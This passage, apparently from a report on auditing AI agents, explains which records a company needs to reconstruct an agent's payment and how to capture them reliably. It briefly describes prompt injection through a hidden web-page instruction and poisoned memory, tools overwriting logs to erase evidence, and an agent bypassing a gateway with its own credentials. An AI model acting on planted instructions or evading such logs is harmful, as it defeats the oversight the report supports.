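Technical standards could eventually answer that question. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a project, ISO/IEC 24970, on logging events in AI systems. Individual engineers have also submitted proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing unless the IETF adopts it. It expires after at most six months unless its authors renew it.

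*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a payment, which an ordinary log may record without linking it to the user's request or to any approval. The draft proposes four linked kinds of record: conversations with the user, actions, delegations of authority, and changes in what the agent was allowed to do. The service that carries out an action would record the request it received instead of relying on the agent's report.

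Recording how authority changes over time would help with the $48,000 payment. Suppose a manager raised the agent's limit at 13:50 and lowered it again at 15:00. Someone checking the limit months later would conclude that the agent had exceeded it, but a record of both changes would show that the payment was within the limit at the time. The draft covers events, prompts, model responses and much of the context about authority, but its record types don't guarantee a copy of everything in the model's input. The first version was set to expire on 19 November 2026.

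*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more detailed log format but keeps less of the content. Each entry identifies the agent, its software version, the type of action and the outcome. For privacy, the draft prohibits raw inputs and outputs and replaces them with hashes, short codes that software computes from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, but nobody can turn the hash back into the text. If the bank supplied the payee and account number, an investigator might be able to rebuild the exact payment request and confirm that its hash matched. She could not recover the remembered note this way, because she would already need a copy of it to compare.

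The draft allows companies to keep the original content in a separate system that links to the log. For high-risk systems, it also requires one entry recording the authorisation decision before money moves and another recording the result afterwards. It recommends keeping entries for twelve months for high-risk systems and six months for others.

Its account of the law is less reliable. It gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties, although the amendment had already postponed them when this version appeared, and it attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. It also wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the lifecycle of AI systems. The draft's tables of legal requirements are not proof that the format satisfies them. This version expires on 19 February 2027.

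*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) focuses on the check made before an action. The proposed record would show how risky the system judged the action to be, what level of human oversight that risk required, whether the requirement was met, and whether the check happened before the action. For the invoice, it could show that the system classed a $48,000 payment as low risk and let it through without asking a manager. That would explain why there is no approval, but not why the model chose the wrong account. The draft expires on 25 February 2027. Zagarella offers it to a "proposed AUDIT working group", so in August 2026 the IETF had not yet set up a group for this work.

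### The invoice under these rules

The company that paid the $48,000 is neither a bank nor a broker, and paying suppliers is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III. Ordinary accounting and payments laws are the most likely to apply. Kuehlewind and Birkholz cite the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's payment services directive as examples of rules requiring transactions to be attributable, authorised and auditable. An auditor applying such rules would want the invoice, the payment and the approval, but would have little reason to ask for a note in the agent's memory. The company could therefore meet its legal duties and still be unable to explain where the wrong account number came from.

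| Rule or draft | Does it bind the company for this payment in December 2026? | What following it would preserve | Events, context or reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and payments law | Probably, depending on the country and the type of company | The transaction and its authorisation, for a period that national law sets | Events and some context |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | No. The duties have not started, and supplier payments are not a listed high-risk use | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Events |
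| US swap-dealer rules | No, the company is not a swap dealer | Messages, instructions, terms and later events, mostly until five years after the contract ends | Events and much of the context |
| US broker-dealer rules | No, the payment is not a securities order | Orders for at least three years and main ledgers for six | Events |
| MiFID II, RTS 6 | No, the agent is not trading | Trading activity and software changes, with high-frequency orders kept for five years | Events and some context |
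| SR 26-2 | No, it is guidance for banks and excludes agentic AI | Nothing specific to agents | None |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | No, it is voluntary | A log of the system's events | Events |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | No, it is a draft | The request, the payment, any approval and the agent's authority at the time | Events and some context |
| Sharif | No, it is a draft | The payment's time and outcome, with hashes of its details, for a recommended six months | Events |
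| Zagarella | No, it is a draft | The risk rating, the oversight it required and whether the check came first | Context about the control, and the reason for requiring it |

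## Listing what must be recovered for each action

None of these rules or drafts gives the paying company a complete list of what to recover for its agent's payments, so the company has to write its own. It needs a separate list for each type of protected action, because a payment and a deleted database raise different questions. The list for payments should start from the questions people are likely to ask about one. A field is *required* if at least one of those questions has no answer without it, and *useful* if it only makes an answer quicker or more convincing.

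The questions must be precise enough to identify records. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) calls a claim about an agent auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A manager approves our large payments" specifies none of these. A better version is "every payment above $10,000 in March had a manager's approval, under version 3 of the payment policy, before it reached the bank". Most of the necessary fields come straight from that sentence: the amount, the policy version, the approver's role, and the times of the approval and the payment. The company must then find out which system holds each one.

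The fields fall into ten groups, which run from what the model received to what the action changed.

### What the model received

An investigator needs the exact *instructions and tool definitions* in the model's input to tell whether the agent disobeyed its instructions or followed bad ones. A tool definition describes what a tool does and which arguments it takes. Suppose the payment tool's definition included the instruction to use "the most recent account number". A model that took the number from a remembered note was following that instruction, and the company should correct the definition.

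The *user input* shows who asked for the action and what they asked for. For the payment, this is the invoice and the email it came in, including the sender's address. Without the email, it may be impossible to tell whether the invoice came from the supplier or a fraudster.

*Retrieved material* shows whether the agent had correct information. The company needs the text of the vendor record and the payment policy as the model received them, with an identifier and version for each. The text alone may not be enough. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents fail when they use tools, explains that evidence supports an action only if it concerns the same thing in the same state. Before refunding a charge called C2, for example, an agent needs evidence about C2, not about a different charge for the same amount. Similarly, the agent might have read an accurate record of a supplier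 with a similar name. A log that kept the account number but not the record's identifier would hide the mix-up.

Each item needs its own version because the items change on different schedules. According to *Reproducing an AI Decision Eighteen Months Later*, a practitioner's article on tianpan.co, providers retire a hosted model after roughly 12 to 18 months, while companies edit their standing instructions much more often. Rebuilding a search index can also change which passages a system retrieves, even if no one edits a document.

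*Memory* shows where a false belief came from and which other actions it affected. In a fictional share trade described by Ren and colleagues, an agent reads an altered headline on Day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys shares on Days 3 and 5, and a loss prompts a review on Day 9. If the records link the belief to the headline and both orders to the belief, the reviewer can trace the loss back to the headline, then find both affected orders and leave an unrelated bond trade alone. The memory field therefore needs the text of each note, when the agent wrote it, and what the agent based it on.

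*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a chain of events that is harder to trace. An agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction and is long enough to trigger compaction, which drops one of the user's constraints. The agent then saves some of the page's content as a note in memory, retrieves the note in a later session, and takes a prohibited action. Someone with records of only the later session could see the note but not where it came from.

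### What the agent did, and with which model

*Tool calls with their arguments and results* show what the agent asked other systems to do and what they sent back. Some proposals leave out the arguments that matter most. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to identify agents and give them permissions. An IETF working group adopted the draft, and the version that replaced it, known as AIMS, sets seven minimum audit fields. According to Zhao, these include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could record a payment request without the account number.

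A call and its result also need separate entries. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, considers an agent that appears to send the same payment instruction twice. A transcript with two requests and two responses usually can't show whether the payment service ran twice or a single payment left two visible records. An investigator needs to know when the harness sent each request, whether the service carried it out, and whether the harness saved the result. In the log format that *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes, a finished call produces a second entry with the same identifier as the first, so an investigator can easily spot a request with no matching result.

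The *model version and settings* show whether a change of model could explain a change in behaviour. The log must record the exact version, because providers often offer a general name that points to whichever version is current. That name alone doesn't identify the version that made the payment.

### Which rules and permissions applied

An auditor needs the *rules in force* to judge the payment by the policy of that day instead of today's. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a service that checks each tool call against an organisation's rules before the call runs. The service allows the call, refuses it or requires a person's approval, then records the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier for the call. If the paying company recorded only the final result, "allowed", an auditor could not tell whether the $48,000 payment had satisfied the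 approval rule or a faulty configuration had left that rule out.

*Authority and approvals* show whether the agent had permission to make the payment and whether anyone approved it. When one agent delegates to another, the record should include both the permissions it requested and those it obtained. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), one agent asks for a second agent to be given a refund tool and the right to pay up to 5,000 rupees. The system grants neither because the first agent has no payment rights to pass on, so a log of the request alone would make the second agent look authorised when it was not.

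An approval in the agent's own log can be similarly misleading. Zhao gives a hypothetical example of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment, naming the recipient and the file. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but this shows only that someone confirmed something under the user's account. The firm's authorisation server, which issues the approvals that count, has no approval for that email, although the mail gateway shows that it was sent. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim that a person approves every such email.

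The approval must also cover the details of the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a control that ties an approval to the exact arguments the reviewer saw. Without this control, a manager could approve a $48,000 payment to a genuine supplier, and the agent could send the money to a different account with an apparently valid approval on file.

### What the action changed

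The *action as executed* is what actually happened. For the payment, it comes from the bank's record of the receiving account, the amount and the time.

The *resulting state* shows what harm remains and whether anyone can undo it. The company's ledger may list the invoice as paid although the supplier has received nothing, or the bank may have returned the money a week later. Without this field, the company could pay the supplier again without knowing that it could still recover the first payment, or it could leave a debt unpaid.

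### Two purchases that both end in APPROVE

*DNative-Twin* gives a formal account of what a record needs to contain. It begins with two runs of a purchasing agent that would look identical in a log of final outputs, because both return APPROVE. In the first, the agent reads a current alert about the supplier, applies the valid purchasing policy, receives a successful response from the budget system and sends its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the second, the alert is out of date, the budget check times out, and an informal override produces the same result.

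To tell such runs apart, *DNative-Twin* defines the state relevant to a decision at time t as

Sₜ = (Bₜ, Kₜ, Pₜ, Tₜ, Hₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ)

where:

- B is what the decision is about, such as a purchase request.
- K is knowledge with its versions, such as the supplier alert.
- P is policies, constraints and grants of authority.
- T is tools and their observable condition, such as a budget check that has timed out.
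- H is the people or machines authorised to act, with their roles.
- A is the agents and their skills.
- O is signals of the outcome.

An item belongs in the state if changing it could alter what the agent or an authorised person ought to know or do. The same test works for a field list, which would include the account number in the remembered note but not how many milliseconds a database query took.

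*DNative-Twin* also distinguishes whether a rule is *traceable* (someone can establish its source and version), *valid* (it was in force at the time) and *applicable* (it covered the case at hand). Suppose the paying company has a standing approval for invoices below $10,000. An auditor can find the document and see who signed it, and it was in force on the day of the payment, but it does not cover an invoice for $48,000. A rule v is applicable, written App(v, Sₜ) = 1, when the state Sₜ satisfies both the rule's scope and its preconditions, so Valid(v, t) = 1 does not imply App(v, Sₜ) = 1. A log entry of "approved under standing approval" may correctly identify a valid document that did not cover the payment, so the rules field should include each rule's conditions as well as its version.

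### Recommending an action and committing to it

An agent's recommendation and the act that gives it effect are separate events in *DNative-Twin*. In its worked example, the agent recommends approving a purchase request, a manager reviews the recommendation under a recorded grant of authority, and her approval commits the company. The purchasing system later records that it has issued the order. In general, a commitment a requires a recommendation r, an authorised actor h and a grant of authority g such that:

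- h committed to a, either as r recommended or in a modified form;
- g authorised h;
- g was valid and applicable at the time of a.

The actor can be a machine working within authority that a person granted in advance. For a payment below the approval limit, the model's tool call would be the recommendation, and the payment software would commit the company to the payment under its spending limit. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly says that when a group of agents discusses a decision, a record of the discussion can show which warnings they raised, but the discussion doesn't give anyone authority to act.

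The condition for reconstructing a commitment a combines three requirements. Let R₁, …, Rₘ be the kinds of record that must lead to a, let Anc(a) be the records from which a chain of links reaches a, and let C(a) be the constraints on a. Then Recon(a) = 1 exactly when:

1. for every j from 1 to m, some record in Anc(a) is of a kind in Rⱼ;
2. the outcome of a is on record, or the record marks it as pending;
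3. every constraint in C(a) holds.

The minimum version has six kinds of record: the object of the decision, evidence, knowledge or a policy rule, an agent or a tool call, an authorised actor, and a grant of authority. The constraints cover matters such as timing, versions and whether each rule applied.

This definition is valuable because it requires links as well as records. A manager's approval in the company's files does not count until something connects it to this payment. But the minimum version would be too lenient for the $48,000 payment. One piece of evidence meets its evidence requirement, so the payment could pass with the invoice on file and the remembered note missing. The company needs to name each item it must recover.

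The definition is also too strict in one respect. *DNative-Twin* distinguishes a missing record from a recorded decision that broke a constraint, but both lead to Recon(a) = 0. If the records prove that the payment had no valid approval, the payment does not qualify as a commitment, although the money has gone. An investigator would consider proving this a successful reconstruction, and probably an important one. The company should therefore use its list to check only whether it can recover the rules and the authority, and leave the auditor to decide whether the payment complied.

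### Comparison with the signals for trading agents

Ren and colleagues address the same problem for financial auditors and list ten signals that a firm should record. The signals appear here from the most to the least commonly recorded in the studies the researchers reviewed.

| Signal | What it shows | Counterpart in *DNative-Twin* |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | The agent's explanation for its action, with the confidence it states | None |
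| Time-stamped inputs | What the agent used, where it came from and when it arrived | Versioned evidence and knowledge |
| Model version and configuration | Which model, prompt and settings were running | Recorded for reruns, but not in the minimum |
| Messages between agents | Which agent passed on which belief or task | Links for delegation |
| Evaluation over time | Whether confidence and performance held up | None beyond the outcome of each decision |
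| State and memory | When a belief entered memory, and which decisions read it | Versioned knowledge |
| Order linked to intent | The rationale, checks and authorisation behind an order | Recommendation, commitment and grant |
| Human intervention | Who approved, overrode or escalated an order, and why | Reviews and authorised actors |
| External records | What an exchange, broker or similar source recorded | Outcome signals, from any source |
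| Identical-input replay | Whether the decision repeats | A separate step after reconstruction |

Both accounts link an action to its inputs, authority and outcome. Ren and colleagues give more weight to memory and to sources outside the agent's control, which would help the company find the wrong account number and confirm where the money went. *DNative-Twin* is more exact about authority, because none of Ren and colleagues' ten signals separately covers whether a valid rule was applicable. Neither account lists tool definitions separately.

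Three of the ten signals do not belong among the required fields for a single action. Evaluation over time concerns many decisions, and a replay is a test run afterwards. Reasoning is the agent's own account, and it is the only self-reported field in Ren and colleagues' model record of a share order.

They nevertheless include reasoning in their test of whether a study records enough to reconstruct a decision. The other four elements are time-stamped inputs, the link from order to intent, the model version and configuration, and human intervention. No study they reviewed records more than three of the five, so none would pass even if reasoning were removed from the test. These results are provisional because one person classified the studies and often worked from summaries.

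### What a tool returned and what the agent made of it

Suppose the vendor database returns a record saying that the supplier's bank details "changed on 3 March, confirmation pending", and the agent writes in its notes that the details are up to date. The record is an observation, and the note is an interpretation. If the company's log stores both as the same kind of message, or keeps only the note, an investigator may conclude that the database listed the new account as confirmed. She would then look for a fault in the database, even though the agent had misread a warning.

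For this reason, Jarmak recommends storing observations and interpretations as different types of entry. A tool's response, an error code or a test result is an observation, and a model's statement about what it means is an interpretation. An observation can also be wrong, since a database may hold false information, but if the harness recorded the response directly, the entry reliably shows what the database returned.

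Keeping the original observations also lets a company check a summary against them and correct its mistakes. Jarmak gives the example of a service that passes from one owner, Priya, to another, Luis. A profile that keeps only the current owner doesn't show who approved a decision before the change. With the original entries, the company can write a new summary that includes the dates.

The company should still keep the agent's interpretations. A summary that the agent wrote early in a task often becomes part of the model's input later, which makes it part of the action context. An investigator needs the summary to see what the model received, and the original response to see whether the summary was accurate. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a system for reviewers that links an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks behind them.

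*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that a record never use the word "verified" alone, but also state who or what did the checking, on what evidence, and how independent the checker was of the agent. On its own, "bank details verified" could mean that an employee phoned the supplier or that the agent compared the invoice with its own note.

### The field list for the invoice payment

The company will probably have to collect these fields from several systems. *DNative-Twin* rates an agent's trace as strong on the steps the model and tools took but weak on authority and outcomes. It rates a business workflow log as strong on the state of the process but weak on the model's steps. These ratings are general judgements about types of record and are not based on product tests.

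For the $48,000 payment, there are twelve required fields.

| No. | Field | What the company must recover | Likely source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions and tool definitions | The exact text in the model's input when it requested the payment | Harness | Required |
| 2 | User input | The invoice and the email that carried it, with the sender and time of arrival | Mail system and harness | Required |
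| 3 | Vendor record | The text the model received, with the record's identifier and version | Harness and vendor database | Required |
| 4 | Payment policy as read | The text the model received, with its version | Harness and document system | Required |
| 5 | Memory | Each note the model received, when the agent wrote it and what it was based on | Harness and memory store | Required |
| 6 | Tool calls | Every call in the task, including blocked and repeated ones, with arguments and results | Harness | Required |
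| 7 | Model and settings | The exact model version and the settings for the request | Harness and model provider | Required |
| 8 | Rules in force | The policy version, limits and conditions at 14:02, with the result of each automatic check | Policy and payment software | Required |
| 9 | Authority | The agent's identity and spending limit at 14:02, and who granted them | Permissions system | Required |
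| 10 | Approval | Who approved which payee, account and amount, and when, or a statement that nobody requested approval | Approval system | Required |
| 11 | Payment as executed | The receiving account, amount, time and bank reference | Bank | Required |
| 12 | Resulting state | Whether the ledger shows the invoice as paid and whether any money came back, or a note that this is pending | Ledger and bank | Required |
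| – | Stated reasoning | The agent's explanation, labelled as its own account | Harness | Useful |
| – | Earlier payments | The accounts that previous payments to this supplier went to | Ledger | Useful |
| – | Running data | The duration, cost and token count of each step | Harness | Useful |

Fields 4 and 8 are separate because the model could have read last year's policy while the payment software enforced this year's. If someone tampered with the vendor record, the evidence of who did it belongs in a different list, because changing a vendor's bank details is itself a protected action.

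A field counts as recovered only if the company can recover every part of it, so an approval without the account number it covered counts as missing. Each record also needs an identifier that ties it to this payment. In Zhao's example, the agent's log lacks both the approval and the identifier for one email, and the authorisation server's log for that hour is lost. An auditor can't decide whether that email complied, even though other records of the email survive.

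### A shorter list for an answer

An answer needs fewer fields because the system changes nothing outside the conversation. The answer to the employee who asked how much unused leave she could carry over needs five.

| Field | What the company must recover | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The employee's words and any earlier conversation the model received, with her identity and the time | Required |
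| Retrieved material | The text of each passage the model received, with the document's identifier and version | Required |
| Access rights | What she was entitled to see at the time, and the filter the search applied | Required |
| Model and settings | The exact model version, settings and standing instructions | Required |
| Reply | The exact text she received | Required |
| Search ranking | The order of the results, including passages the system left out | Useful |
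| Later use | Whether anyone relied on the answer, and for what decision | Useful |

The reply must be the one she received, not one the model generates later. If the assistant also remembers earlier conversations, any notes it supplied to the model become a sixth required field. If the assistant can book the leave as well as explain the policy, the booking is an action and needs its own list.

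## Capturing the context when the agent acts

Some of the twelve fields will still exist when a dispute begins. The bank keeps its record of the payment whatever the company does, and the ledger still lists the invoice. But the text in the model's input may last only seconds, because the harness assembles it for a single request and can discard it afterwards. The company therefore has to copy the short-lived fields while the agent is working, and it should store the copy before the payment is made.

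### Four places to record an action

A company can record an agent's action inside the harness, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, at the model provider, or at the system that carries out the action. None of these four places captures all twelve fields.

| Place | What a recorder there can capture | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The request to the model, the reply, memory notes, tool calls and results | Changes the provider makes to the input; what the bank actually did |
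| Gateway before the tools | Each call's arguments and result, the rule check and the approval | The model's input; often, who delegated the task; any call that goes around the gateway |
| Model provider | The input after the provider's own changes, the exact model version, the full reasoning | Approvals, the company's rules, and what happened after the model's reply |
| Receiving system | The action as executed and its effect | Nearly everything that led to the request |

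The harness can capture the most context, but its records are often the least protected. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep their log in a plain text file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. An attacker who planted the wrong account number could also erase the evidence. The paper recommends letting only the agent's core software write to the log, and storing it where entries can be added but not changed.

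The recorder's position in the harness also matters, because the conversation history that many harnesses save may differ from what the model received. *Delivered, Not Used* points out that a harness can insert a remembered note into an outgoing request without saving the note in its history. The paper's recorder therefore copies requests as they leave for the model. In the $48,000 case, a company that relied on the saved history might miss a note that was in the model's input.

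Aegis is a gateway that intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis stores the call's full arguments, output, time and policy decision, with separate entries for blocked and pending calls. It identifies the agent that made a call more reliably than the chain of people and agents behind the call. A gateway also has no record of what an agent does when it bypasses the gateway by using its own bank credentials.

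For most companies, the practical arrangement is to copy the model's input as it leaves the harness, record the rule check and the tool call at a gateway, and collect the bank's record afterwards. A shared identifier has to link these three records.

### The order of the steps

For the $48,000 payment, the procedure would run as follows.

1. When the model requests the payment, the harness gives the payment an identifier and attaches it to every related record, including the request to the bank.
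2. The harness saves the exact input that led to the request, the model's reply, and the model version and settings.
3. The gateway checks the payment against the company's rules and saves each result, the policy version and the agent's spending limit. If a manager has to approve the payment, the gateway also saves the payee, account and amount she was shown, and her answer.
4. The recorder writes all of this to permanent storage and waits for confirmation.
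5. The gateway releases the payment to the bank.
6. The recorder adds the bank's response, or an entry saying that no response arrived.

The harness cannot predict which model request will lead to a payment, so it has to keep each request until the reply arrives.

Writing the record before the action is an old database technique called write-ahead logging. A database describes a change in a log before making it, so that after a crash it can finish or undo the change. *LogAct* (2026) explains that this method suits agents poorly because database changes have a fixed structure and a known way to undo or repeat them, while an agent may run arbitrary code or act on systems outside the company's control. If the harness crashes just after step 5, the company can't safely repeat the payment from its log, but it will find an entry with no result and can ask the bank what happened.

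*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) offers a reusable component that writes one log entry before an action, another afterwards, and one if the action fails. In its sample code, the entry before the action holds only the time, the session, the action's name and the phase. A company would need to add the arguments and the rest of the context to that first entry, because a crash could prevent any later one.

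### A write that only appears to be finished

Storage software may confirm a write while the data is still in temporary memory, where a crash would erase it. *No Decision Without a Record* tests this risk in a service that approves or refuses agents' tool calls. In one experiment, the researcher set the database to confirm each write before the data reached the disk, then killed the database. Over five runs, it lost seven decisions that the service had already sent to clients, at least one in each run. The surviving log still passed its integrity checks because the lost entries were the newest, so there were no later entries to reveal a gap.

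With the database's normal setting, which waits for the disk, the same crash lost nothing. The researcher then tried 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and a full disk. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision a client received was in the log.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a recorder that prevents confusion about whether an entry is safe by returning a signed receipt showing whether it has reached permanent storage. A gateway could refuse to release a payment until it has a receipt confirming permanent storage. If a write fails, the recorder stops accepting entries so that it does not leave a gap in the numbering.

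Writing the log entry before sending the answer means the log can include decisions that reached the client late or never. The log in *No Decision Without a Record* included 287 decisions whose clients never received an answer, and 4,548 that arrived after the two-second limit the product's own client software applies. Under strict settings, that software would have refused those calls, although the log might show them as allowed. An entry marked "allowed" therefore doesn't prove that the payment took place, so the procedure needs step 6 and the bank's own record.

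### Blocking the action or letting it proceed

If the recorder cannot write the entry at step 4, the company can block the payment (failing closed) or let it go ahead (failing open).

*No Decision Without a Record* tests both settings through the product's client software. A client set to fail closed refuses the call, while one set to fail open saves a gap marker to its own disk, showing that the call had no recorded decision, and then runs the call. The researcher made 17,810 calls in 20 runs, and the database, the decision service or a supporting cache crashed in 15 of those runs. With the client set to fail closed, no call ran without a recorded permission. With it set to fail open, every call left a decision record, a gap marker or both.

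Blocking makes the agent depend on the storage behind its log. In the runs with a database crash, the closed clients refused 199 of 2,183 calls. When the researcher delayed database traffic by 50 milliseconds in each direction, only 173 of the 1,415 strict requests sent during the slowdown received a decision.

If the action is allowed to proceed, the model's input may be lost permanently, although a gap marker will show the company that something is missing. The action would probably count as a failed reconstruction, but the company would at least know about the failure.

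If the software cannot save the context, blocking is the better choice for most protected actions. A supplier can usually wait an hour for its money, and the company marked the action as protected because it wanted evidence. The exceptions are actions where delay causes harm, such as cutting off a hacked server or stopping a fraudulent transfer. The company should name these in advance, and have the software save a gap marker and alert someone each time one goes ahead without its context saved. If the software cannot save even the marker, a person should take over.

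Companies also need to check default settings. The product in the study fails open by default, even for agents that are supposed to obey its rules. The study also cites a gateway whose first logging queue silently lost data in live use, and the policy software Open Policy Agent, whose decision log discards its oldest entries when its buffer is full. Both designs prioritize keeping the service running over keeping every record, which is reasonable for monitoring but unsuitable for payments.

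### What the delay costs

Nian and colleagues report that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, with delays of no more than 14.7 milliseconds in 95% of cases and 23.1 milliseconds in 99%. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1% of even a one-second response. The measurement covers extracting the call, sending it to the gateway, classifying it and checking the policy, but they don't list a wait for permanent storage, so the full procedure could take longer.

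On one laptop, Beshane measured a median of about 0.14 milliseconds for an entry held in temporary memory and 16 milliseconds for one that had to reach the disk. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports a median of 6.34 milliseconds for writing an audit entry to a database in a working product, although from only 20 measurements. These tests used different machines and recorded different things, but all the medians are far too short for someone waiting for a payment to notice.

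Volume is a more serious limit than delay, because entries in a single ordered log must wait for each other. Beshane's recorder fully stored about 240 entries a second, no matter how many workers fed it. The service in *No Decision Without a Record*, again on a laptop, sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer, which would be more than 5 million payments a day. A company could still reach the limit if it sent every file read and database query through the same log, which is another reason to reserve the full procedure for protected actions.

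Storage space is unlikely to be an obstacle. A model input of 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) takes up roughly 0.8 megabytes in English. If the company took 10,000 protected actions a year and saved 20 such inputs for each, it would need about 160 gigabytes a year before compression. Theft is a greater concern, because a complete log can contain personal data and details of access credentials, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns.

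### Why protected actions must be exempt from sampling

Two common settings prevent a company's existing tracing software from supplying this evidence, even though it follows each task through the company's systems. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out message content by default, so the company has to turn on content recording for any agent that can make payments. Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of tasks, which is enough to measure how fast a service runs.

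If the company keeps a random 10% of its traces, it will lose the traces of about nine in ten payments. An investigation that needs both the payment's trace and the trace of the earlier task, in which the agent saved the wrong account number, would have only a 1% chance of finding both. Keeping every trace that contains an error would not help with the $48,000 payment, because it went through without an error.

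The exemption from sampling has to cover the whole task. Sampling software often decides whether to keep a task's record when the task starts, before the model requests a payment. By the time of that request, the steps in which the agent read the invoice may already be gone. The company can keep the record of every task by an agent that has a payment tool, or store each record temporarily until the task ends and then discard it if the task included no protected action.

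### Snapshot or pointer

The company can save either a snapshot, which is the text the model received, or a pointer, which is a reference to where that text is kept. Pointers are smaller and avoid another copy of confidential material, but they can fail in a way that is easy to miss.

The assistant that told an employee she could carry over ten days of leave might have logged that it used passage 214 from the company's document store. When the personnel department changes the leave policy, the search software divides the documents into passages again and renumbers them, so passage 214 now describes parental leave. The manager can still look up passage 214 without getting an error, but the text isn't what the assistant read.

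*ContextNest* traces this problem to the usual design of document search. When a document changes, the software typically replaces the old passages with new ones and doesn't keep earlier versions. Saving the employee's question and searching again doesn't solve the problem. In the paper's test on 1,060 documents, a common method of searching by meaning returned different documents for 80% of 50 queries when they were repeated. Keyword search returned the same documents every time, but it would still find today's policy instead of the old one.

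ContextNest makes pointers more dependable by keeping old versions of each document. Each time someone publishes a change, the system assigns a new version number and stores the author, the time and a hash of the content. It saves a full copy of every tenth version and only the changes for the others. To recover an old version, it starts from the nearest earlier full copy and applies the changes in order.

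Version numbers alone do not show which versions of different documents were current at the same time. ContextNest therefore creates a checkpoint whenever anyone publishes a document. Each checkpoint has a number and lists every published document with its version at that moment. If the assistant's log records that it read the leave policy at checkpoint 12, the manager can open that version, check its hash, and read every related policy as it stood then. Links open the latest version of a document unless they include a checkpoint number, in which case they open the version from that checkpoint.

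The system also logs each time an agent retrieves a document, with the version and the checkpoint. That entry shows what ContextNest supplied, but the harness may have shortened the text before sending it to the model, so the company still needs a copy, or at least a hash, of the text as sent.

Live data, such as the contents of a vendor database, is harder to recover because ContextNest normally stores only the instructions for fetching it and a hash of the result. An optional feature called staging also keeps the result. The paper suggests that staging would let an auditor recover the evidence six months later, but by default the system deletes staged results after 30 days. Because the supplier complained only after several months, the paying company would have to extend that period or mark the result for keeping.

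Pointers suit large documents in a store that keeps every version for as long as a dispute could arise. The company should take snapshots of anything that can change without the old version being kept, including vendor records, web pages, the agent's remembered notes and replies from other systems. For protected actions, saving a snapshot of the whole input is usually simpler and safer.

### Conversations that the provider stores

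A conversation identifier also points to content stored on the provider's servers. OpenAI lets a harness send only the newest message and the identifier of the previous response, and its server adds the earlier messages. A recorder that copies the harness's requests would then save only the newest message and the identifier.

According to OpenAI's *conversation state*, the company keeps responses for 30 days by default, and customers can turn this storage off. The 30-day limit does not apply to content that a developer attaches to a separate "conversation" object. If the agent made the payment in March using the default method and the supplier complained in June, the identifier would no longer retrieve the response.

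Even within the 30 days, an investigator could rebuild the wrong input. Instructions in a request's instructions field apply only to that request, while those in an opening developer message remain in the conversation. An investigator who found "never pay a new account without a phone call" in the first request's instructions field might wrongly assume that it still applied at the payment. The recorder should therefore save the instructions with every request. The harness can also resend the whole conversation each time, as Codex does, so that the company's copy is complete.

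### Compaction and cleared tool results

Compaction can leave the company with a record that is unreadable, or with one that contains more than the model received.

When a conversation passes a length that the developer has set, OpenAI's server-side compaction replaces earlier material with an encrypted item, which OpenAI describes as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. The item can contain the definitions of tools that the developer added during the conversation, so a model could use a payment tool whose definition appears nowhere in readable form in the latest request.

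The company cannot decrypt the compaction item, but it can keep everything that went into it, including the earlier messages and definitions. It can use these to work out what might have survived the compaction, but it can't confirm that any particular message or definition did. If the agent ignored an instruction from early in the task, the company might never learn whether the model still had that instruction.

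With Anthropic's system, a saved request can contain more than the model received. Anthropic's *Compaction* explains that the model writes a summary into a special block, and that on later requests the server drops every message before that block. The harness may still send those messages, so a saved request could include the full invoice when the model received only a summary of it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a similar feature that removes old tool results on the server before the text reaches the model. An investigator therefore needs the compaction and editing settings that applied to a saved request in order to interpret it.

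A company can avoid much of this by controlling when compaction happens. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* says developers can request a summary when they want one, have the server produce one at a set length, or write their own summarising step. It recommends requesting a summary where that option is available. If developers request the summary or write their own step, the harness can save the original messages and the summary together, and it can avoid compacting just before a payment.

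Another approach moves text out of the model's input without destroying it. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) presents a system that lets an agent file away bulky material and leave a short summary in its place, with the file's location, size and a code for checking that it is unchanged. The system was designed to help agents with long tasks, and it solved 38 of 75 on one benchmark, compared with 17 for a standard agent. The exact text remains available as evidence unless the agent deletes it, so a company would want a separate copy that the agent cannot delete. Xu and colleagues also caution that the file preserves only what the model received. If a database returned only the first page of a long record, the file will not contain the other pages.

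### Reasoning that the company cannot read

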